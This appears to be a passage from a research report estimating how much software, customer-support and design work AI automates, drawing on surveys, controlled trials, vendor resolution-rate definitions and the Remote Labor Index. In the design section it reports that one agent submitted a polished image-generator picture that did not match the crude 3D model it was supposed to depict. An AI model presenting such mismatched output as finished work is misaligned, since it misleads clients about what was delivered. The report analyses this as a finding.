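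AI research also differs from typical software development. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure and manage projects, but they spend much of their time on experiments and training runs, which an online shop's developers would never encounter. Those developers do work that is rare in an AI lab, such as maintaining a ten-year-old payment system.

### How much developers say they can delegate

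Survey figures are lower than the shares of code written by AI, but they are also older. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that the engineers could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones.

The questionnaire leaves some doubt about what that number means. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked engineers how much of their work they could fully delegate in a year's time, and the lowest of its five answers was 0–20%. If the question about the present used the same bands, "up to 20%" is the bottom answer, which an engineer who could delegate nothing would also have chosen. Engineers were also estimating what they *could* delegate, which may be more than they did.

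A year later, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, by its own ratings. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it covers different staff, uses a looser standard than full delegation and comes from work records instead of people's impressions. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is better evidence of the trend, because Anthropic measured both figures in the same way.

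Claude users have higher expectations. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports the answers to Anthropic's spring 2026 survey. About 33% thought AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, another 14% said 60–90%, and around 4% said it could do their whole job. The headline seems to overstate this result, because the combined 51% put the share at 30% or more, not half or more.

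### Whether AI makes developers faster

Developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them are unreliable, as METR showed in a 2025 randomised trial. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises the design. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

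Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This well-known result was sound for its setting, but it isn't evidence about the agents of late 2026, because it concerns tools from the first half of 2025 and developers who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add.

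In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither rules out a slowdown. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

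This probably makes the measured gain too small. Suppose AI would halve the time a developer needs for one task and make no difference on another. If she submits only the second because she doesn't want to risk doing the first by hand, the trial shows no benefit. Time was also hard to record when a developer ran several agents at once, because the experiment's method was designed for tasks done one after another.

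*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether some tasks benefited more from AI. AI produced a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developer who gained the most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. Developers made their predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, so the larger speed-up on those tasks suggests that they can tell to some extent where it helps. The result also fits METR's worry that developers held back some tasks from the experiment, because they had most reason to hold back the ones they expected to go much faster with AI.

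A controlled trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed developers down. Another at the end of that year found a possible speedup, but the result was uncertain. Both trials predate the models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 figures. A new trial would be harder to run, because the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

### Code that passes tests but is not good enough to merge

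For most of the past two years, AI companies have reported their models' programming ability with SWE-bench. This benchmark gives a model an open-source project and a real bug report, then uses automatic tests to check whether the model's change fixes the bug. Scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in about two years, but a reviewer still has to accept a change that passes the tests.

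METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark. The Decoder reports that four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. The projects were scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, which runs tests. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

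Maintainers sometimes reject good human work too, so METR also had them judge human-written changes and used those decisions to adjust the result. Even after the adjustment, the agents' scores were only about half their benchmark scores. At that rate, a model with a benchmark score of 60% would produce an acceptable change for around 30% of the bugs. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, maintainers rejected changes because the code was poor, because it broke other parts of the project, or because it didn't solve the problem. The tests are supposed to catch changes that don't solve the problem.

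This result may understate what the agents can do, because they had only one attempt, while human developers normally get comments from a reviewer and try again. METR says it isn't claiming a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities. Automatic tests can also err in the other direction and fail a correct change, because, as OpenAI points out, developers often write tests to confirm one particular solution when the problem can be solved in other ways.

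Code quality has also improved since those agents came out. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by spring 2026, though some disagree. By May 2026 Claude was succeeding at 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Another Claude model judged the sessions, so the figure doesn't measure how often a reviewer would decide to merge the code.

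In a survey of workers in general by Epoch AI, a research group, respondents used 66% of AI's output with minor revisions or none. Only 6% of the output needed no changes, and they redid most or all of 5%. If developers behave similarly, a change can count as accepted even if it took some of a person's time.

### From written to accepted

The evidence on leading AI companies is recent, but most of it comes from the companies themselves. The evidence on everyone else is more independent but at least a year old. In several places, open-source projects have to serve as a proxy for ordinary firms. This is a weakness because a volunteer maintainer and a bank's software department may have very different standards.

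| Stage | Leading AI companies | Ordinary firms and open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the code | Over 80% of merged lines, or 90% and more with scripts and experiments (Anthropic, 2026) | About 30% of US Python functions on GitHub at the end of 2024 (Daniotti and colleagues), probably well above that now |
| AI finished the task unaided | 46% of delegated 2–4 hour tasks and 35% of 4–8 hour tasks (OpenAI, October 2026) | Between a few per cent and most tasks, depending on difficulty, with no good average |
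| A reviewer would accept the result | Most AI-written changes after review and correction, with no published first-attempt rate | About half of the changes that pass automatic tests, for agents up to late 2025 (METR) |
| AI did most of the work, by human time | About 26% of AI research and development, none of it fully autonomous (Anthropic, August 2026) | Probably below the leading companies' share |
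| Time saved on tasks people still do | Staff estimates imply 1.7 to 4 times the output | From about none to a fifth, with tools from late 2025 (METR) |

If Claude's ratings are about right and Anthropic is representative of the leading companies, roughly a quarter of working time is a reasonable upper estimate of the share automated at those companies in August 2026. The share has been rising quickly, so it could be considerably higher by now.

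Ordinary firms are probably behind OpenAI, partly because of cost. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but an online shop would. At $2,400 a day, an agent would cost the shop more than most of its developers do. The shop could use cheaper models or fewer agents, but it might not then match OpenAI's success rates. The evidence for such firms is consistent with AI having automated anywhere from a few per cent to about 20% of developers' time, and the lower half of that range seems more likely for those that still use AI mainly as an assistant.

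## How much customer support is automated?

Companies that sell AI for customer support advertise that it resolves 60% to 98% of enquiries, but only about a fifth of support departments have cut staff because of it. Much of the gap comes from how vendors count enquiries, and some from which enquiries AI can resolve.

### How an AI agent handles an enquiry

To handle the refund request for the broken lamp, the AI agent behind the online shop's chatbot has to identify the request, look up the refund policy and the order, issue the refund, and then close the case or hand it to a person. Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started* describes a similar process for Agentforce, the AI agent on the business software company's own help site. A language model classifies what the customer wants, and this determines which instructions and actions apply.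 Agentforce then uses account records and help articles to write its answer.

Each step can fail. The AI may issue a refund when the customer wanted a replacement, or it may retrieve last year's returns policy and give a fluent but wrong answer. If it can't make payments, it can only explain how refunds work. At the end, it may treat the customer's silence as satisfaction, or hand over the case without the details, so the customer has to start again.

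Some of these failures have little to do with the language model. Talkdesk, which sells contact-centre software, found that 98% of companies had deployed AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, but only 15% had AI agents coordinated across departments. *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration* (Knight, 2026) reports that respondents named compliance (50%), security (48%) and disconnected systems (45%) as obstacles.

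Companies also keep some enquiries away from AI on purpose. Fin, an AI agent from the company formerly called Intercom, labels a conversation "constrained" if Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer. For example, a business may have set Fin to pass on every message about a certain topic, or a customer may say hello and then ask nothing.

### Containment and resolution

Containment is the share of enquiries in which the customer never reached a person. Resolution is the share in which the AI solved the customer's problem. Suppose the shop's chatbot receives 1,000 enquiries in a month, with these invented results:

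| What happened | Enquiries |
|---|---|
| The chatbot passed the customer to a person | 200 |
| The customer left before getting an answer | 150 |
| The customer got an answer but telephoned later about the same problem | 130 |
| The customer got an answer that didn't help, and gave up | 70 |
| The chatbot solved the problem | 450 |

The shop could report 80% containment, because 800 customers never reached a person in the chat. Its resolution rate is 65% if it counts everyone who got an answer and asked for nothing more, and 52% if it excludes those who telephoned later. Excluding the 70 who gave up lowers the rate to 45%, but the shop could identify them only through a survey or a review of the transcripts. Staff deal with 330 of the enquiries, although the containment rate suggests 200.

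### Published resolution rates

*The AI resolution rate gap* (Jovanović, 2026) compared the public claims of twelve vendors on 5 September 2026. Ten published a resolution rate, with a median of 74.5%, but only three defined a resolution and none gave the number of conversations behind its figure. Three of the ten advertised a maximum, such as "up to 98%", which may describe a single unusually successful customer.

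All three vendors that define a resolution count some conversations in which the customer stops replying. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves for 24 hours without asking for more help. This includes frustrated customers who give up, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the case over. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin removes the resolution. Zendesk waits 72 hours and has a language model judge whether the reply was relevant. Help Scout excludes customers who go on to search its help articles.

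Jovanović works for Outlearn, a smaller vendor, and applied these rules to its 29,003 conversations from October 2025 to August 2026. The AI closed 45.9% of them without a person and handed over 5.7%. In the other 48.4%, the visitor left or stopped replying. Counting all of those as resolved would raise Outlearn's rate from 45.9% to 94.3%. The true figure is probably in between, since many people leave a chat once they have their answer. Nearly a third of the conversations came from one month, so even the lower figure may not be typical.

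The resolution rate also depends on which conversations are counted. In July 2026, Fin stopped including constrained conversations, in which it was active but could not answer. In Fin's example, a company has 1,000 conversations, of which Fin is active in 750, can answer 500 and resolves 250. The new rule raises the resolution rate from 33% to 50%, although Fin still resolves 25% of all conversations. Fin calls this 25% the automation rate, and it is the closest of the three figures to the share of enquiries that are automated.

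Earlier in 2026, Intercom gave the average resolution rate of its AI agent, Fin, as 67%. Fin's *Improve customer engagement with the #1 AI Agent* gives it as 76% by September, counting only conversations that Fin had the opportunity to answer. If excluding the other conversations shrank the denominator by 12%, that would explain the whole increase. Fin has probably improved too, but these averages can't show by how much. Fin reports an average automation rate of 78% among its ten best customers in each industry, so a typical customer's rate must be lower.

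Salesforce said in mid-2026 that Agentforce had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. The Swedish payments company Klarna (2024) said that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. This is a weaker claim than Salesforce's, because a chat the assistant handled may not have been resolved.

| Company | Published figure | What counts | Commercial interest |
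|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | 76% average | Customer confirms or leaves, among conversations Fin could answer | Charges $0.99 per resolution |
| Zendesk | Up to 80% | Silence for 72 hours, if a model judges the reply relevant | Sells the AI agent |
| Help Scout | 73% average | Customer gets a reply and takes no further action | Charges $0.75 per resolution |
| Salesforce | 70% of 4.3 million inquiries | Inquiries "resolved" on its own help site | Sells Agentforce, with a price per resolution |
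| Klarna | Two-thirds of chats (2024) | Chats handled by AI | Presents AI savings to investors |
| Outlearn | 45.9% of 29,003 conversations | AI closes the case, and silence doesn't count | Sells a rival product and advertises its stricter count |

A vendor that charges per resolution has a reason to define "resolution" loosely, because it earns money from every silent customer it counts as resolved. Salesforce's pricing rule is somewhat stricter than Fin's because Salesforce doesn't charge when the customer gives negative feedback, but many dissatisfied customers leave without saying anything.

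### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month and was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. The company reported that customer satisfaction matched that of human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes instead of eleven. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures because it suggests that the assistant was solving problems as well as ending chats.

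The figure of 700 agents described an amount of work, but some have since read it as a count of employees replaced or dismissed. Salesforce says Klarna replaced 700 employees in 2023, and Chum (2026) is headlined *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"). TechRadar had pointed out at the time that the figure was unrelated to the roughly 700 people Klarna laid off in 2022, before the assistant existed.

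If full-time agents work 160 hours a month, 700 of them work 112,000 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Customers used to spend much longer, eleven minutes. Staff may have handled several chats at once, and some people who chatted with the assistant would never have contacted a person. In either case, the assistant's two-thirds share of chats doesn't mean it automated the same share of Klarna's support hours.

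In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for support again so that customers could always reach a person. Chum reports that Klarna had found it needed experts for complicated cases. But Klarna kept its AI assistant, and in November 2025 said it did the work of 853 full-time agents. Klarna stopped trying to rely on AI for nearly everything, but the amount of work it automated kept growing.

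Klarna says its total headcount fell by 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. That figure covers every department, so it can't show how many support jobs AI replaced.

### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce put Agentforce on its help site in October 2024. Nine months later, VentureBeat reported that it was resolving 84% of queries. Support cases had fallen by only 5%, and the company had moved 500 support engineers to other roles. The most likely explanation for the gap is that most people who asked Agentforce a question would otherwise have read a help article or searched a forum, so answering them didn't replace paid work.

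Fortune (2025) quoted Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, in September 2025 saying he had cut support from 9,000 "heads" to about 5,000, or by 44%, because he needed fewer. If staff worked at the same pace, a 5% fall in cases would have justified cutting about 450 of the 9,000, close to the 500 who moved. AI may have saved much more work by September, or made the remaining staff faster, but the published case figures don't account for the other 3,500.

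TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* puts the saving in support costs since the start of 2025 at 17%, also well below 44%. A spokesperson said that Salesforce no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. The company later described the reduction as attrition and redeployment, and said it had redeployed hundreds of people. If that means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 of the jobs disappeared in some other way. If the company's account is right, most of those were vacancies it didn't fill.

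Salesforce's published resolution rate later fell to 63% and then rose to 70%. A change in the counting rule or in the mix of questions seems a more likely cause of the drop than a sharp decline in the product. SightsIn Plus reports, second-hand, that senior leaders had lost some confidence in language models, which failed to follow complex instructions, and were moving towards more predictable, rule-based steps. The report describes a change in how support is automated, not a return to human support.

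*Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Agentforce had handled 4 million inquiries in 15 months, twice as many as human agents, who therefore handled about 2 million. If Agentforce resolved 70% of its inquiries, or 2.8 million, the automated share of all inquiries would be between 47% and 58%, depending on how many of the human agents' cases it had passed on to them. The automated share of the work that people used to do would be smaller, for the same reason that cases fell by only 5%.

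Salesforce has continued to cut jobs and invest in automated support. In August 2026 it announced 133 redundancies, its third round of the year. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, notes that the official filings don't mention AI, although Benioff credits AI. In September Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin (Salesforce, 2026), so two of the best-known resolution rates now come from the same company.

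### What support managers and customers report

Gartner sells research and advice, so it has less at stake in any one product's resolution rate, though it does business with both technology vendors and support managers. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20% had reduced staffing because of AI, while 55% had stable staffing and were handling more customers. If enquiries rise by a quarter and staff numbers don't change, AI or faster work must account for a fifth of the new total.

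Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31% of leaders had made AI-related layoffs or planned to by March 2027, and 85% were giving their human agents wider responsibilities. The 31% includes plans, so it doesn't show that cuts had risen from 20%. Both figures are shares of organisations, not jobs.

Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Klarna fits the prediction, but a forecast is weaker evidence than a survey of companies that have already rehired.

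Customers' wishes also limit automation. Oral (2026), in *Yapay zekâ müşteri hizmetlerinde sınıfta kaldı*, reports that 87% of customers want a human agent. Oral also cites Gartner research showing that customers don't reject AI altogether, and that their main condition for accepting it is that they can reach a person directly when they need one. A company can offer this and still automate most enquiries if few customers ask for a person.

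### When AI helps the person who answers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study of AI in customer support, followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company as the company introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The study therefore doesn't measure what share of chats AI resolves on its own.

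The company gave agents access to the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare how agents' results changed when they got access with changes over the same period among agents still waiting. This design is weaker than random assignment because it assumes that the two groups' results would have followed the same trend without the assistant.

Agents with access to the AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. In the study's 2023 working paper, which put the average at 14%, novice and low-skilled agents gained 34%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from successful past conversations, so it probably passed on habits that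 the best agents already had.

These gains are augmentation, because a person still answered every customer. But they can reduce paid hours. If workers resolve 15% more issues per hour, the same number of issues takes 13% fewer hours, even though the automated share is zero. The study also provides little evidence about how many chats a current AI agent could finish alone.

A newer experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly assigned an assistant to human agents. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues) found that the assistant shortened chats and improved customers' ratings but had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. This is a good reason to measure satisfaction and repeat contacts separately. Fisher reports that at PenFed, a US credit union, an assistant that transcribes calls and updates records has cut call handling time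 by 10% and the work after each call by half. Those are the company's own figures, without a control group.

### Tests of repeated success

A support agent that gets the same refund right one day and wrong the next is hard to leave unsupervised. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that sells AI support agents, designed *τ-bench* to measure this kind of inconsistency. In the test, one language model plays a customer, and the AI agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records in a shop's or airline's database. The agent passes if the database is correct at the end, regardless of how polite it was.

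The test's main measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent completes the same task in all *k* attempts. In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on one attempt, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

Newer models do far better. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on single attempts at the telephone-company tasks in *τ²-bench*, a successor test. If the model had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) would be about 76%. If it always failed on the same 3.3% of tasks and succeeded on the rest, its pass^8 would be 96.7%. The second pattern is easier to manage, because the company can send those tasks to a person.

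OpenAI's result is more than a year old, and current models are probably even more reliable. But the simulated company has a complete policy and a tidy database, so a high score doesn't show that an AI agent will cope with a real company's contradictory help pages.

### Which enquiries AI finishes, and what they cost

AI most easily resolves enquiries that are frequent, low-stakes and answerable from the company's records. Examples are order tracking, password resets and refunds under a fixed policy. Fisher reports that the wine platform Vivino uses an AI agent for order lookups and account queries, and employs 37 human agents for 74 million users. Florida Prepaid, a college savings provider, uses AI to handle 75% of the calls it receives during business hours.

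People still handle most disputes, suspected fraud, requests for exceptions and problems that span several systems. Mistakes in these cases would be expensive, and the records may not contain the answer. When a customer reports an outage, Salesforce has Agentforce apologise and fetch a support engineer instead of attempting a repair.

Sacra, which researches companies for investors, estimates in *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing* that vendors charge about $0.99 to $1.50 per resolution, while a case handled by a person costs $10 to $15. These figures aren't directly comparable because the human average includes long, difficult cases, while AI mostly resolves short ones. At $20 an hour, a support worker who resolves a short case in three minutes costs $1 in wages, about the same as Fin's fee.

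Klarna's forecast also suggests a smaller saving. At the first month's pace, its assistant would have held 27.6 million conversations in a year, so the forecast gain of $40 million is about $1.45 per conversation. Unsolved enquiries reduce the saving further. In the invented shop, a vendor with Fin's price and silence rule would charge about $644 for 650 resolutions, but only 450 of those customers had their problem solved, so the shop would pay about $1.43 per solved problem.

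At companies that send most of their enquiries to an AI agent, the agent probably finishes around half of them, judging by Outlearn's strict count and the estimate for Salesforce. The share of hours automated is lower. If the other half take a person three times as long as the enquiries AI finishes would have, AI has automated 25% of the hours. Many companies send a smaller share of their enquiries to AI, so the share of hours automated across all customer support is probably well below a quarter.

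## How much design work is automated?

AI produces images far more easily than it completes design commissions. Anyone can use it to generate a polished picture of a lamp in under a minute. But when researchers gave AI agents whole freelance projects, most of them visual, the best agent in July 2026 matched the professional's work on about 16%. Designers may be losing work despite that low score, because clients seem to be commissioning fewer small jobs.

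### What a client asks for

A picture is often only a small part of what a design client pays for. One client wanted to redesign a bathroom and furnish an apartment, and sent a scanned floor plan from a property register, photographs of the bathroom and some measurements. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reproduce the brief, which asked for:

- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a board of materials and a 3D model that the client could edit
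- six furniture layouts, with dimensions in feet and inches although the scanned plan was metric
- lighting, electrical, flooring and toilet installation plans for one of those layouts
- a tracing of the original plan, to scale, as an editable drawing file.

An image generator can supply realistic images for a room design, but little else the design needs. The plumber needs exact measurements, such as the distance from the toilet to the wall. The images also have to show the same room from every angle, and the design has to be editable so that a cupboard can be moved if the client changes their mind.

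The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three AI models delivered. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made this with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was a misshapen block without surface textures. Fable 5, from Anthropic, drew the most accurate floor plan and built the most detailed 3D model of the three, but the Center for AI Safety says a client still wouldn't have accepted it as finished work.

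Another client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone swapped for a pointed oval one, plus realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. This flaw is easy to miss in a picture but would matter to a jeweller working from the 3D model.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

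Both commissions come from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built with the data company Scale AI. The team recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work, where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours. It paid them an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. The team collected 550 projects and kept 240 after discarding those with missing files, private information or other problems. The 240 include some that the team found elsewhere online or commissioned. Each project consists of the brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

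The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and eleven of the 23 are design: video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture, product design, game art, illustration, interiors, logos, presentations, and web and mobile design. The rest include music, data analysis, translation and web development. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, attribute the tilt towards multimedia to the practical requirement that judges be able to see or hear the result in a web browser.

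The index also leaves out most kinds of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving them out makes the index understate how much of all freelance work AI could do, but doesn't affect the results for design. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which probably has the opposite effect.

For each project, three people independently compare the AI's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The majority decides. An AI version counts as a success if it is at least as good as the professional's, and judges overlook a flaw in the AI's work if the professional's has a similar one. The team first tried scoring with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The index calls the share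 of successes the "automation rate", though it measures how often judges find the AI's work acceptable.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence of the judges' accuracy. The team re-examined every success and checked a random sample of 50 projects for AI work that judges had wrongly rejected. It found none, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

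The test also leaves out revisions. Agents receive one complete brief, can't ask questions and submit once. Having only one attempt probably lowers their score, as it may have for coding agents, but the complete brief probably raises it.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the index came out in October 2025, Manus was the best agent, succeeding on six of 240 projects. The next best succeeded on five, so the early rankings depended on one or two projects. The table shows how the best scores changed. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

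| Date | AI system | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 15 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 20 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 38 | 15.8% |

Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes in 218 projects, and 15.8% to 38 in 240. The evaluators probably judged the other 22 projects later and accepted three.

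The difference between those two figures is much smaller than the uncertainty in either. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the true rate for Fable 5 could be between about 11% and 21%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the launch score.

Part of the rise could come from a better set-up. At launch, agents normally had an hour and at most $30 of computing for each project, a set-up that Brand and Burnham suspected had held the models back. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 design and office programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent also inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The longer time limit and extra software were already in place when Opus 4.5 scored about 4%, so they explain little of the later rise to 15.8%. The inspecting agent may explain more,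 but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had one, so the gap between them mostly reflects the models themselves, perhaps helped by Fable 5's larger budget.

The July scores are probably out of date. The newest model on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* late that month was Fable 5, and developers have since released several stronger models. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, another test of professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol passes 30.3%. Those percentages don't convert into RLI scores, because the tasks and marking differ, but they make it likely that the best current model would score well above 16% on the RLI. However, newer models don't always do better at this kind of work. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25% on the RLI, below several older systems.

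### Which projects AI completes

The published scores cover all 240 projects, so 15.8% isn't the rate for design. If design made up 70% of the projects, the design rate could be anything from zero to about 23%. Mazeika and colleagues break down the results only by describing which projects succeeded at launch. Agents did best at sound effects and audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, and charts that need only code. One success was a pair of Halloween advertisements for Facebook, in which Manus combined the client's food photographs with a discount code. This kind of work is close to generating an image, since the client needs one flat picture with the right words on it.

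Agents did badly when several files had to fit together or when they had to check something visually, as in architecture and games. About 46% of the AI submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files and 15% were inconsistent; some had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, or a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch. These percentages are for 2025 agents, and newer models presumably submit fewer broken files. The faults in the bathroom and the ring suggest that the problem is moving from missing files to poor workmanship.

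In software, OpenAI's agents finish a smaller share of longer tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long the professional had taken, the success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Many design projects take people a long time because they involve a lot of fiddly detail, which a computer can sometimes produce in minutes. Brand and Burnham mention a set of earbud animations that took 60 hours. Agents still failed at some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time. Short design jobs therefore won't necessarily be automated before long ones.

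This also affects how much money the successes are worth. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these had cost clients $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, because it succeeded mainly on cheap ones. Cost rises with working time, and the newer models do as well on long projects as on short ones, so the share of value they complete is probably closer to the share of projects they complete.

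A client who tried AI first would also pay for the failures. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each success would cost about $950, more than the average designer's fee in the index. The real cost was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that most projects wouldn't reach it. The client would have to open about six sets of files to find one that was good enough. At launch, the judges took an average of 11 minutes per project, so checking six would take a little over an hour. A client without the judges' training might also miss a bad 3D model.

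### Why an AI judge gave inflated scores

Paying people to inspect hundreds of projects is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead. The judge opens both sets of files in the relevant programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted the judge's strictness until its average acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human judges' 3.3%.

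The AI judge passed far too many of the newer models' projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing two models.

The Center for AI Safety says the AI judge failed on newer models because judging a design requires the same skills as making one. To discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was unrelated to its 3D model, a judge has to open the 3D model and look around inside it, and current agents are bad at operating that kind of software. Better AI models also make more convincing pictures, which could be why the judge was accurate for earlier models but not for newer ones.

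Many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's success rates for software also rely on AI judges. Those judges read text and code, which suit language models better than 3D files, so their error may well be smaller. But the result is a reason to distrust any AI judge that nobody has checked against human judges on the latest models' work.

### Demand for freelance design

Data from freelance marketplaces can show whether clients have stopped paying people for design work, whereas tests measure only what AI could finish. A firm that uses AI in place of an employee has to dismiss someone or leave a vacancy unfilled, but a client who no longer needs a freelancer just doesn't post the job.

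Small jobs seem to be disappearing fastest. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. An event poster or a simple website change typically costs that little, and clients can now do this work themselves. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. The gap is better evidence of AI's effect than either figure alone, because a weak economy or a move to rival sites could reduce all kinds of work. It isn't proof, since clients may cut cheap projects first for other reasons.

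Huxiu also cites the data company Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories. Writing fell by 32% and translation by 20%. Design is one of the 12, so it probably fell too. The CHRO Association's *AI is reshaping work but not replacing it*, a summary of Upwork's annual report, says that graphic design held steady among the skills that US clients want most. These findings could both be true, because if postings for every skill fell by a fifth, graphic design would keep its place in the ranking even though designers had a fifth fewer jobs to apply for. Upwork also has a commercial reason to stress the ranking, because it earns money when clients hire people.

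Some design work is growing. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average pay per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total spending on them rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than other projects, which can be true even while average pay per creative contract falls. However, both companies benefit from the conclusion that AI creates work.

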